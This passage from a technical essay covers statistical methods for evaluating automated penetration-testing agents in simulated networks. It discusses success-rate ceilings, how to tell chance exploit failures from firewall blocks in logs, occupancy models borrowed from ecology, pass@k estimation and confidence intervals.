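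Suppose an agent has four attempts per run and succeeds 78% of the time. The ceiling is 80.6%, so even a perfect agent would fail in 19.4% of runs, compared with this agent's 22%. The agent achieves about 97% of the highest possible success rate, and better decisions could add fewer than three percentage points.

With five attempts, the ceiling would be 93.2%, and the same 78% success rate would fall about 15 percentage points short of it. With three attempts, the ceiling would be only 50.4%, so a 78% success rate over many runs would probably be due to an error, such as a wrong probability or a simulator that doesn't count every attempt.

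A defender lowers these ceilings. If the defender has a 20% chance of noticing the agent and ending the run after each failed attempt, the second term in the formula shrinks by a fifth. The ceiling falls from 0.806 to 0.746 with four attempts and from 0.932 to 0.827 with five.

All the figures in the table assume fresh draws. With fixed draws, the chance of success stays at 0.504 however many attempts the agent makes. An evaluator can also work out a ceiling for each generated copy of the network separately. The ceiling is then 1 for the roughly 50.4% of copies in which all three exploits work, and 0 for the others.

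When each attempt is a fresh random draw and the step limit is generous, NASim comes close to allowing the endless retries that Hoffmann criticises. With 1,000 attempts, the best possible success rate is almost 1 on network A but still 0 on network B. On runs this long, chance failures hardly affect what a perfect agent can achieve, so an evaluator should look for blocked paths first.

### Larger networks

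Most networks allow several actions, so the calculation has to find the best one in every state. The best action can depend on the limit. In the earlier example, one exploit took 10 seconds and worked half the time, while the other took 20 seconds and worked 80% of the time. Starting with the faster one gave the shortest expected time.

Suppose the agent has only 20 seconds and can't retry. If it starts with the faster exploit, its chance of success is 0.5, because a failure leaves too little time for the slower one. Starting with the slower exploit raises the chance to 0.8, which is the ceiling. With 30 seconds it can try both, so the order no longer affects its chance of success.

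Calculating the best success rate exactly is much harder than checking whether it is zero. Steinmetz and colleagues generated simulated networks with up to 24 hosts and as many exploits, each of which an attacker could try once. They gave their programs 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The best programs solved 9 of the 15 problems without a budget limit and 63 of the 90 with one. Speicher and colleagues report that finding an optimal policy is feasible only for networks of up to about 25 hosts.

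Detecting dead ends early speeds up these calculations because a program can ignore everything that follows them. Steinmetz and colleagues replaced each random action with several certain ones, one for each possible outcome, and let the planner choose the outcome it wanted. A state is a dead end if, even with this perfect luck, no plan can reach the goal or every plan that does would exceed the remaining budget. One of their search methods solved 718 of 925 problems of various kinds with the best form of this test, compared with 581 without it.

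When an evaluator can't calculate the best success rate a network allows exactly, they can still bound this ceiling from above and below. Any policy's true success rate is a lower bound, because the best policy must do at least as well. Speicher and colleagues get a lower bound from the single most promising sequence of attacks. A strong agent's success rate, measured over enough runs, can also provide one. On real machines, successfully replaying a reference solution shows that the ceiling is above zero.

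To find an upper limit on the ceiling, the evaluator can look for a step that every route must include. In network A with four attempts, the agent needs at least one attempt for the web server and one for full control, which leaves at most two for the database server. The chance that at least one of those two works is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, so the ceiling is at most 0.91. This limit is easy to calculate but loose, since the exact ceiling is 0.806.

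Such limits are often enough to judge an agent without knowing the exact ceiling. If an agent succeeds 78% of the time and the ceiling is at most 85%, it achieves at least about 92% of the best possible success rate.

The best success rate a network allows can also be low. Steinmetz and colleagues observe that the chance of a successful attack is typically small in their penetration-testing problems, and that their programs quickly found it to be below 20%. If the best possible rate on a network is 16%, an agent that succeeds in 15% of its runs is doing almost as well as any agent could.

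### How StochNASim keeps its networks solvable

StochNASim creates a new network of five to eight hosts for every run, so nobody can inspect each one by hand. It relies on NASim's own network generator, which is designed to guarantee a route to the sensitive hosts in three ways:

- Every subnet contains at least one vulnerable host.
- An attacker can gain full control of every sensitive host.
- The firewalls between parts of the network allow traffic to at least one vulnerable service.

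Together, these rule out networks like B. An evaluator could confirm this by running the reachability check on each new network, which would take very little time at this size.

If exploits and privilege escalations each succeed with probability 0.9, a perfect agent that needs ten successes and has 20 attempts will fail less than once in a million runs. The actual step limit is far higher. According to *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies*, the original NASim allowed 1,000 steps for networks of five and eight hosts, and StochNASim raised the limit to 5,000.

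The paper's stated reason is that cutting runs off too early would make the problem artificially easier. The concern is probably with training, where a cut-off gives a lost agent a fresh start, even though a shorter limit also leaves it less time to succeed. To choose the new limit, the researchers let an agent take random actions for 100,000 runs. They multiplied its average number of steps by ten and rounded up, so the average must have been about 500 steps or less.

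Raising the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 steps barely affects the ceiling, which was already close to 1, but it increases the success rate of slow agents. Suppose an agent that acts at random has the same small chance of finishing at every step and needs 500 steps on average. It would complete about 86% of its runs within 1,000 steps and more than 99.9% within 5,000. With the higher limit, its success rate would be almost the same as an expert's, and an evaluator would have to compare the number of steps or the reward to tell them apart.

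### Whether full knowledge is a fair standard

Judging an agent against this ceiling may seem unfair, because the evaluator calculates it knowing every host's software and every firewall rule. The agent has to discover these by scanning, which takes steps.

A small example shows how much this can matter. A server is vulnerable to one of two exploits, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right exploit works on 80% of attempts and the wrong one never does. A scan takes one step and reveals which is right. The best possible success rates are:

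| Steps allowed | With full knowledge | If the agent must find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

With one step, the agent can only guess. With two, it can scan and then attack, or try each exploit once, and either plan succeeds 80% of the time. With more steps, it should scan first. An agent that succeeds 78% of the time with two steps is 18 percentage points below the full-knowledge ceiling of 96%, but only 2 points below the best possible rate for an agent that has to explore.

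So the objection is justified when steps are scarce, but when there are plenty, a scan hardly reduces the agent's chance of success. Subtracting the scan from the step limit can also overcorrect. With a limit of one step, it lowers the ceiling to 0, although a guess would succeed 40% of the time.

Ideally, an evaluator would compare an agent's success rate with the best rate achievable from the same starting information. Calculating that rate means solving the hidden-configuration model, which is difficult for the reasons given in the previous section. For most networks, the evaluator will have to use the full-knowledge ceiling instead, and treat a success rate below it as a sign that the agent might be able to improve.

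Poor exploration counts against an agent under either ceiling. This includes forgetting scan results, since an ideal exploring agent would remember everything it found. In StochNASim, a scan's result appears only in the agent's next observation, so an agent that doesn't keep a record loses it. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies* compared several ways of giving agents a memory. An agent with a running record of everything it had found needed about 1 million training steps to reach stable performance, while the others needed 2 to 4 million.

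The objection also doesn't affect which networks count as impossible, because the ceiling is zero on the same networks whether or not the agent has to explore. An agent that has to explore can't reach a goal that is out of reach even with full knowledge. If an agent with full knowledge can reach the goal, one that picks its actions at random has at least a tiny chance of choosing the same sequence.

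## Why failed runs look alike

An agent that fails on a solvable network and an agent that fails on an impossible one can leave identical logs. Whether an evaluator can tell the two failures apart depends on the *record*, meaning everything the evaluator kept from the run. Two causes of failure are *indistinguishable* on a given kind of record if they give the same record with the same probability:

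P(record | cause 1) = P(record | cause 2), for every possible record

If a failed run's record is more likely under one cause than the other, it is evidence for that cause. If only one cause could have produced the record, a single run is enough to identify it. A more detailed log can therefore distinguish two causes that look the same in a less detailed one, with no change to the agent or the network.

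### Three records of the same failure

With one try per step, a run on network A or B can end when the exploit against the database server fails. The cause is an unlucky draw on A and the firewall on B.

If the evaluator keeps only the final outcome, the record is "failed" in both cases, so the causes are indistinguishable.

A list of the agent's actions doesn't separate them either. On both networks it contains one exploit against the web server and one against the database server, and then it stops. But the list does show where the run ended, which is evidence about the network. The table gives the expected counts for a perfect planner with 500 runs on each network:

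| What the evaluator knows about a failed run | Runs on A | Runs on B | Probability that the network is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 248 | 500 | 0.67 |
| It ended at the web server | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| It ended at the database server | 120 | 400 | 0.77 |
| It ended at the attempt to gain full control | 28 | 0 | 0 |

A failure at the web server happens before the agent reaches the firewall, so it doesn't show whether the network is A or B. A failed attempt to gain full control proves that the network is A, because no agent gets that far on B.

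The most complete record contains the simulator's reason for each failed action and the true state of the network at each step, including the firewall rules. With this record, one failed attempt on the database server is enough to identify the cause.

Lists of actions can also reveal differences in skill that don't show up in outcomes. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, three types of agent each needed 15 to 20 steps on average to finish. One type scanned hosts and then chose matching exploits, while another tried every exploit in turn without scanning. The test networks had two operating systems and two services, so there were only four exploits per host and guessing took few steps. On networks with more varied software, the guessing agent would probably fall behind.

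An evaluator can record more than the agent observes. NASim's *Environment*, the reference page for the simulator's main class, lists a full-observability setting that is off by default. The evaluator can save the true state separately and leave this setting off, so that the agent still has to explore.

### NASim's error flags

NASim has three error flags, and its documentation defines each with an example:

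- **Connection error:** the action failed because of a connection problem, such as a target that the agent could not reach.
- **Permission error:** the agent did not have the level of access that the action requires.
- **Undefined error:** the action failed for some other reason, such as a random exploit failure.

A firewall block fits the description of a connection error. If the simulator labels it that way, the two failures at the database server are easy to tell apart, because the agent gets an undefined error on network A and a connection error on network B.

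The same flag can still have different causes. A connection error can mean that the agent hasn't discovered the host yet and should scan, or that a firewall is in the way and the agent should look for another route. StochNASim's networks vary in size but its action list has a fixed length, so it fills the unused slots with actions that do nothing, and these also return a connection error.

According to the release notes in NASim's *Network Attack Simulator*, version 0.7.5 added the undefined error in December 2020 because agents' initial observations were indistinguishable from later ones. That problem is different from confusing random failures with firewall blocks. A plausible explanation is that, before this version, a random failure set no flag and revealed nothing new, so the agent received much the same observation as at the start, before it had acted.

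### The order of the checks

An exploit can also fail because the host doesn't run the software that the exploit targets. The label for this failure depends on whether the simulator makes the random draw before or after it checks the software. NASim's documentation doesn't give the order, so readers can't tell from it exactly what an undefined error means.

Suppose an exploit has p = 0.8, and an agent tries it 100 times on a host with the right software and 100 times on a host with the wrong software. The right host gives about 80 successes and 20 undefined errors in any case. For the wrong host there are three possibilities:

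| How the simulator works | Undefined errors on the wrong host | Probability that the software is wrong after one undefined error |
|---|---|---|
| It draws first, then checks the software | About 20 | 0.50 |
| It checks the software first and labels a mismatch differently | 0 | 0 |
| It checks the software first and labels a mismatch "undefined" | 100 | 0.83 |

The last column assumes that the two hosts were equally likely beforehand.

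If the simulator makes the random draw before checking the host's software, an exploit that could never work still returns an undefined error 20% of the time. An exploit aimed at the right host returns that error at the same rate, so the error is no evidence about the software. An evaluator who counted undefined errors as chance failures would attribute some of the agent's wrong choices of exploit to bad luck.

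An evaluator can find out whether the random draw or the software check comes first by reading the source code or running a short experiment. For the experiment, the evaluator can set an exploit's success probability to 0.5 and try it 20 times on a reachable host that doesn't run the targeted software. About ten undefined errors would mean that the draw comes first, while none or 20 would mean that the software check does. Logging each host's true configuration alongside the flag is even safer, because the evaluator can then see whether the exploit fitted the host.

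The agent has no such log. StochNASim shows a zero both for a feature that a scan found to be absent and for one that the agent has never scanned. The best agent in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies* kept a running record of its discoveries, but that record left out the outcome flags. The agent could see from its latest observation that an exploit had just failed, but it had no stored count of earlier failures on the same host. The missing count matters little when a suitable exploit works 90% of the time, as it did in that paper. With less reliable exploits, the count would be the agent's main clue that an exploit doesn't suit the host.

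Simon and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity in their training set-up by hiding useless actions from the agent. The agent could not choose a target that it had not discovered or could not reach, or an exploit that didn't match the host's operating system and service. However, the list of permitted actions seems to reveal information that the agent would otherwise have to scan for, so an agent scored with this help has faced an easier task than one scored without it.

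### Separate penalties and real error messages

C-CyberBattleSim, an extended version of Microsoft's simulator, separates random failures from firewall blocks more explicitly. It checks machine states, firewalls and vulnerability data for every action (C-CyberBattleSim, *POMDP Formulation*). It also has separate penalties for failing the success-rate check, being blocked by the local firewall, being blocked by the remote firewall and having insufficient privileges (C-CyberBattleSim, *Threat Models and Reward Function*). An evaluator who logs which penalty applied can count each cause of failure.

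It is less certain that the agent benefits. Its reward is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties, and the designer chooses the weights. If a failed draw and a firewall block both carry a 5-point penalty, the agent can't tell from the reward which one occurred. Different weights would help during training, but a trained agent of this kind normally chooses its actions from its observations, so the observations also have to include the cause.

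Other simulators differ in how much information they give the agent about a failure. In the AICA Challenge, the reply to a scan includes the origin of its status, which is the network if the agent can't reach the target. Stratosphere IPS, the group that develops the simulator NetSecGame, states only that an action has no effect if its preconditions don't hold. If the agent gets no further explanation, it has to infer the reason from the lack of any change.

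The best of these flags are clearer than the messages a real attacker gets. A simulator can report why an action failed because it calculated the failure, while a real tool must infer the cause from the target's response. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, has a standard list of failure reasons, and several of the descriptions are tentative. An unexpected reply means the target "may not be running the vulnerable service at all". For a timeout, the advice is to check the address and then consider waiting longer. A slow machine, a mistyped address and a firewall that silently discards traffic could each cause that timeout.

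### What repeated failures reveal about the network

Even if the evaluator knows only that each run failed, several failures together are informative, because an impossible network fails every time and a solvable one doesn't. Suppose network A and network B are equally likely beforehand, and a perfect planner attacks whichever one it is. A single run fails with probability 1 − 0.504 = 0.496 on A and with probability 1 on B. By Bayes' rule, after n failures and no successes,

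P(network is B) = 1 / (1 + 0.496ⁿ).

This gives a probability of 0.67 after one failed run, 0.89 after three and 0.97 after five. One success at any point reduces it to 0.

The calculation assumes independent runs on the same network. If the evaluator generates a new network for every run, five failures are one failure on each of five networks, and the probability that any given one is impossible stays at 0.67. Estimating the share of impossible networks is a separate statistical problem.

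When the random draws are fixed, runs on the same copy of the network are not independent, because each one repeats the first. The probability that a firewall caused the failures therefore stays at 0.67 however many runs follow. But because a perfect planner failed on the only route, some step on that route can never work, so the network is certainly impossible to attack successfully.

The result also depends on the agent's skill and on how common impossible networks are:

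| Failed runs in a row | Perfect planner, half of networks impossible | Planner that is right half the time, half of networks impossible | Perfect planner, one network in ten impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The weaker planner fails on network A with probability 0.748, so each of its failures is weaker evidence of a firewall. An agent that never finds the right steps fails on both A and B, so its failures provide no evidence about the network, however many there are. Even when every agent has failed on a network, declaring it impossible is risky, because a weakness shared by all the agents would produce the same failures.

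The evaluator can distinguish A from B in fewer runs if the records show where each run ended. If the evaluator knows that a run ended at the database server, the probability of that failure is 0.3 on A and 1 on B. Three such failures raise the probability of B to 1 / (1 + 0.3³), or 0.97, which takes five runs when only the outcome is known. In a simulator, the evaluator can use the reachability check without any runs, so this inference is mainly useful on networks whose rules the evaluator cannot read.

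### How poor feedback changes what the agent does

The agent has to make the same inference during the run. If its observations don't show why an exploit failed, it has to decide whether to try again or look for another route, and even an ideal agent will sometimes decide wrongly.

Suppose the agent has just failed once to exploit the database server, received no error flag, and has one attempt left. It can repeat the exploit, which works with probability 0.7 if the path is open and never works if a firewall blocks the path. Or it can use a different route that works with probability 0.5 in either case.

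If half of all networks have the firewall, the probability that this one does is 0.77 after one failed attempt. Repeating the exploit would succeed with probability 0.23 × 0.7 = 0.16, so the agent should take the other route. If the network has no firewall, the agent has then abandoned the better path.

If only one network in ten has the firewall, the probability of a block after the failure is 0.27. Repeating the exploit then succeeds with probability 0.73 × 0.7 = 0.51, slightly better than 0.5, so the agent should try again, even though this wastes its last attempt if the network is blocked.

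With a reliable flag, the agent would repeat the exploit after a failed draw and switch routes after a block. Its chance of success at this point would be:

| Share of networks with the firewall | Best choice without a flag | Best choice with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One in ten | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The agent in the middle column makes the best possible use of what it knows, so the gap of 5 or 14 percentage points comes from the simulator's feedback, not from poor planning. An agent that repeats an exploit despite a clear connection error, however, is itself at fault. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to log both what the agent observed and what was true in the simulation.

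### When a defender causes the failure

A defender adds another cause of failure that can't be identified from the final score. In the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition in automated cyber defence, contestants submitted defenders to protect a simulated network against attackers that followed fixed rules. The official evaluation script recorded every action by both sides and the total reward for each run, but not the state of the network.

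In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two of the leading entries, from the teams Cardiffuni and Mindrake. They ran the script 1,000 times for each of nine combinations of attacker and run length (30, 50 or 100 steps). Of the three attackers, one did nothing, one knew the network's layout and one had to explore. The resulting list of actions showed what each side had tried, but made it hard to judge what had worked.

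They therefore changed the script to save the simulator's table of true host states before every move by the defender. By comparing each host before and after an action, they could see which actions had changed anything:

- Between 40% and 45% of the attackers' privilege escalations targeted hosts that they already fully controlled, and so achieved nothing.
- About 40% of the attackers' scans for services targeted hosts that they had already scanned.
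- About 56% of the Cardiffuni defender's actions were attempts to remove an attacker from a host. Removal works only against an attacker with ordinary access, and just 0.26% of the defender's actions were removals on such a host.

Cardiffuni had nevertheless won the competition, and its total reward gave no hint that more than half of its actions were almost always useless.

The state table also shows that when attackers used an exploit on a host they had no access to, they failed to gain access about 62% of the time against Mindrake and 66% against Cardiffuni. The final score alone doesn't show whether these failures came from bad luck, poor choices or good defence.

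Much of the explanation is the decoys, which are fake services that the defender places on a host to attract attacks. Claypoole and colleagues also recorded the number of decoys on each host at the time of each exploit. They conclude that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. However, the defenders did not place decoys at random, so some of the difference between hosts with and without decoys may come from the hosts themselves. Against Mindrake, most exploits on the user subnet targeted hosts with no decoys, while every exploit on the enterprise subnet targeted a host with at least one.

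For the attacker, a decoy works like a blocked path that appears during the run. An exploit aimed at the fake service fails for as long as the decoy is there. After a failure, the rule-based attackers tended to repeat the same attack on the same service, which is sensible if the exploit failed by chance but useless against a decoy. Better feedback would not have helped them, because their rules did not use it.

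Even the table of true states doesn't separate every cause, because Claypoole and colleagues saved it once per time step, and both sides act within a step. If the defender clears a host and the attacker retakes it in the same step, the table shows no change. The researchers could attribute a change with confidence only when the two sides had acted on different hosts. Saving the state after each side's action would remove this ambiguity.

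In CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition, defenders can block and unblock traffic between zones, and the rules on permitted traffic change between phases of the run. A path may be open at step 10 and closed at step 40, so an evaluator can't classify a later failure from a reachability check at the start and needs the rules that applied at each attempt. Attackers in that challenge can also use an action to check whether a service is a decoy. If an attacker keeps trying exploits on decoys without checking, the failure is at least partly its own fault.

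## What repeated runs can and cannot show

Two numbers would separate an agent's skill from the effect of blocked paths: s, the share of the test networks that are solvable, and q, the agent's success rate on those solvable networks. Impossible networks add runs but no successes, so

raw success rate = s × q.

If the agent attacks each network once, the evaluator learns only the product of s and q. The 25.2% from the first section could come from a perfect planner on networks of which half are solvable (s = 0.5, q = 0.504), a weaker agent on networks that are all solvable (s = 1, q = 0.252), or an excellent agent on networks of which 72% are impossible (s = 0.28, q = 0.9). Adding more networks makes the 25.2% estimate more precise but doesn't separate s from q.

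### A second run on each network

Running the agent twice on each network does separate these explanations. If few networks are solvable, the successes bunch together on those few, and if all of them are solvable, the successes are more scattered. Both runs succeed with probability s × q², and exactly one succeeds with probability 2 × s × q × (1 − q):

| Result of two runs | s = 0.5, q = 0.504 | s = 1, q = 0.252 | s = 0.28, q = 0.9 |
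|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 12.7% | 6.4% | 22.7% |
| One succeeds | 25.0% | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| Neither succeeds | 62.3% | 56.0% | 72.3% |

The evaluator can also use two runs per network to estimate s, the share of networks that are solvable, and q, the agent's chance of success in each run on a solvable network. Dividing the share of networks where both runs succeed by the raw success rate gives q, because sq² / sq = q, and dividing the raw rate by q gives s. Suppose that, out of 1,000 networks, the agent succeeds twice on 127 and once on 250. That is 504 successes in 2,000 runs, or 25.2%, so q is 0.127 / 0.252 = 0.504 and s is 0.252 / 0.504 = 0.5. Counting the networks with at least one success would underestimate the solvable share at 37.7%, because it would miss the 123 solvable networks where the agent failed twice.

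These formulas assume fresh draws. Under fixed draws, a perfect planner gets the same result every time on the same copy of a network, so the calculation returns q = 1 and s = 0.252. It therefore counts bad luck from when the simulator created the network as a blocked path.

### The same problem in ecology

With n runs per network, the number of successes follows a *zero-inflated binomial* distribution, which is an ordinary binomial distribution with extra zeros from the impossible networks:

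- P(no success) = (1 − s) + s × (1 − q)ⁿ
- P(k successes) = s × C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k), for k of 1 or more

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Ecologists use this model to count the places where a species lives. A volunteer who visits a pond and hears no toads can't tell whether the pond has no toads or the toads were silent. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) solved this problem with repeated visits. In a simulated cyberattack, the pond is a network, each visit is a run, and hearing a toad is a success. One success proves that the network is solvable, just as one call proves that toads are present. If every run fails, either the network is unsolvable or it is solvable and every run failed by chance, and the model adds the probabilities of these two cases.

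Let N be the number of networks, D the number with at least one success, and S the total number of successes. Leaving out a constant, the likelihood of the results is

L(s, q) = s^D × q^S × (1 − q)^(nD − S) × [(1 − s) + s(1 − q)ⁿ]^(N − D).

The best estimates are the values of s and q that make L largest. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, give an example in which observers visit 200 sites twice each and detect a species at 80 of them, with 134 detections in total. The likelihood is largest at s = 0.416 and q = 0.806, so the species probably lives at about 83 sites, including three where the observers missed it.

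The correction can be much larger. MacKenzie and colleagues analysed records from 29 wetland sites in Maryland, each visited about nine times on average. Volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but the model's estimate of where they lived was 49% of sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where volunteers had heard them.

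The model assumes that sites don't gain or lose the species between visits, that nobody reports a species that isn't there, and that detections at different sites are independent. An evaluator of attack agents can meet these conditions by resetting the network before every run and checking that the simulator never records a false success. An agent that remembers earlier runs would be a problem because its success rate would change between runs.

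Research on species surveys can guide the choice of how many runs to make per network. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits per site gave reasonable estimates only when the chance of detection was at least 0.5, while with five or more visits, 0.3 was enough. At lower rates, the model sometimes estimated that the species occupied every site. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues report that the best use of a fixed budget is to visit each site often enough to have an 85% to 95% chance of detecting the species at least once if it is present. Reaching that range would take three or four runs per network for an agent with q = 0.504, and seven to ten for one with q = 0.252.

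Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly argued that ignoring missed detections can work better than correcting for them, and Guillera-Arroita and colleagues confirmed this for one small case. With 55 sites, two visits and a true share of 40%, the corrected estimate had a mean squared error of 0.047, against 0.017 for the uncorrected one. But the uncorrected estimates looked essentially the same when the true share was 80% and detection was harder. Someone who has only the uncorrected estimate can't tell which case applies, and someone who has only an attack agent's raw success rate has the same problem.

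### Hard networks that look impossible

A more serious objection is that the model uses a single q for every solvable network. If every network were solvable, and the agent succeeded 60% of the time on about 34% of them and 7% of the time on the rest, the two-run results would be 12.7%, 25.0% and 62.3%, the same as for the half-and-half mixture. Fitting the model to these results would give an estimate that half the networks are impossible, when none of them is. This would overstate the agent's ability, because some of its failures on hard but solvable networks would be counted as unavoidable.

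Ecologists have met this problem too. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary landscapes. Birds occupy 50% of the sites in the first and 80% in the second, where detection is nearly certain at some sites and nearly impossible at others. After two visits per site, the results from the two landscapes are almost identical, and the basic model estimates that birds occupy 50% and 52% of the sites. After ten visits, the results differ visibly, but the model still estimates only 64% for the second landscape.

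More runs can reveal that a moderately hard network is beatable, but they can easily miss an extremely hard one. If half the networks have a success rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 0, the true value of s is 1 instead of 0.5. Yet ten runs on each of 500 such hard networks would produce no successes about 61% of the time.

A more flexible model lets q vary between networks according to some probability distribution. However, Royle (2006), in *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that different distributions can fit the same survey data equally well and still give very different estimates of how many sites a species occupies. This extended William Link's 2003 result on estimating population sizes. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, responded to Link with a general criterion for when such models are identifiable,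 meaning that no two sets of parameter values predict the same data. An evaluator can use this criterion to choose an identifiable model, but the estimate of s still depends on which one they choose.

In a simulator, the reachability check usually gives s directly. Simon and colleagues generate only solvable networks, so s is 1 and a single run on each network estimates q. The model is still useful for testing the agent. If every network passes the check but the model estimates s at 0.5, the agent's success rate must vary widely between networks, and the agent may never solve some of them.

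### Success within k runs

Many evaluations of AI agents report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds. For an agent with the same q on every solvable network, the average over all networks is

pass@k = s × [1 − (1 − q)^k].

As k grows, (1 − q)^k shrinks towards 0 and the curve levels off at s. The last column of this table is the agent that succeeds 60% of the time on some networks and 7% on the others:

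| k | s = 0.5, q = 0.504 | s = 1, q = 0.252 | s = 0.28, q = 0.9 | s = 1, q = 0.6 or 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 44.0% | 27.7% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 48.5% | 76.6% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 94.5% | 28.0% | 68.1% |
| 50 | 50.0% | above 99.9% | 28.0% | 98.2% |

An evaluator who knew only the raw rate might calculate pass@10 as 1 − 0.748¹⁰, or 94.5%, but the correct figure for the half-and-half mixture is 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this calculation gives too high a figure whenever success rates differ between problems. They study language models that answer the same question many times, and show that the pass@k curve can never rise above the share of problems that the model has some chance of solving. They also show that the curve approaches its limit very slowly when success rates follow a beta distribution.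 A curve that looks flat at k = 10 may therefore still rise substantially.

The limit also depends on the agent, because a solvable network counts as unsolved at every k if the agent has no chance of solving it. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on 28% of the networks and never on the others, while a second succeeds 40% of the time on half of the networks and never on the others. The first agent scores higher on pass@1 (25% to 20%), but the second scores higher on pass@10 (about 50% to 28%). At least half the networks are solvable, so blocked paths can't explain why the first agent stops at 28%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how training affects language models' reasoning, warns that pass@1 and pass@k at high k can move in opposite directions, and it reports the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

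**Estimating pass@k.** It would be wasteful to run a fresh batch of k runs for every estimate. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2021. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs on a network, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the formula 1 − (1 − q)⁵ gives 67%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that this substitution gives a biased estimate. The standard method needs at least k runs, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate is possible with fewer, so ten runs per network can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@20.

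A companion measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that all k runs succeed. In the simple model it equals s × q^k, so pass^2 is the share of double successes in the two-run table.

Comparing the two measures shows whether it is reasonable to assume a single q for all solvable tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. If its success rate were the same on every task it could solve, those figures would imply s = 0.53 and q = 0.65, and it would solve about 6% of the tasks five times out of five. The actual figure was 15.5%. Some tasks must therefore have been much easier for it than others, and attack agents' success rates probably vary between networks in the same way.

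### What follows when every run fails

If an agent's success rate on a network is x, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The largest x that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is the 95% one-sided upper bound on the success rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
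| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For 30 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound. The bound gets closer to 0 with more runs but never reaches it, so repeated failure can't prove that a network is impossible. The calculation in the previous section of how likely a particular network is to be impossible depends on a starting probability and an assumption about the agent's skill. The upper bound depends on neither, but it assumes that the runs are independent.

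A few runs rule out very little. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do office work in business software, describes an expense task that several models attempted three times. Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 each time, which the paper takes as a sign of deterministic failure. But Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. If 0.70 counts as a success, Doubao's three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

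The bound also applies only to the agent that made the runs. If all 100 runs fail, that agent probably succeeds less than 3% of the time, but a better agent might succeed every time.

Even a perfect agent may need an impractical number of runs to show that a network is solvable. In the earlier example, the agent gets one try at each of three very unreliable exploits, so its chance of success is at most one in a million per run. An evaluator would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A simple script could finish them in minutes at the simulation speeds that Schwartz measured, since nearly every run ends at its first action. They would be prohibitively expensive for an agent that consults a language model before each action.

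### Confidence intervals

When some runs succeed, the evaluator needs an interval around the success rate, not only an upper bound. The usual formula, f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed rate and n is the number of runs, is unreliable for small samples. With 0 successes in 10 runs, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 0.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its ends are

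[f + z²/2n ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 0 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 0% to 28%. This is slightly wider than the 26% bound above, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 runs for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which gives an interval of 11% to 60%. For 252 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval is 22.6% to 28.0%.

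All these intervals require independent runs, and runs on the same network are not independent evidence about other networks. A thousand runs on network B would give a success rate of 0 with a very narrow interval, but they would provide no evidence about the success rate on network A.

### Many runs on few networks

Survey researchers face the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household. The standard correction uses the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which measures how similar the results within a group are. Applied to runs on networks, it is 0 if the agent's success rate is the same on every network, and 1 if every network always gives the same result. Bay and Yearick apply the correction to repeated runs of a language model. For the purpose of estimating the average success rate, n runs on each problem are worth

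n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent runs. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

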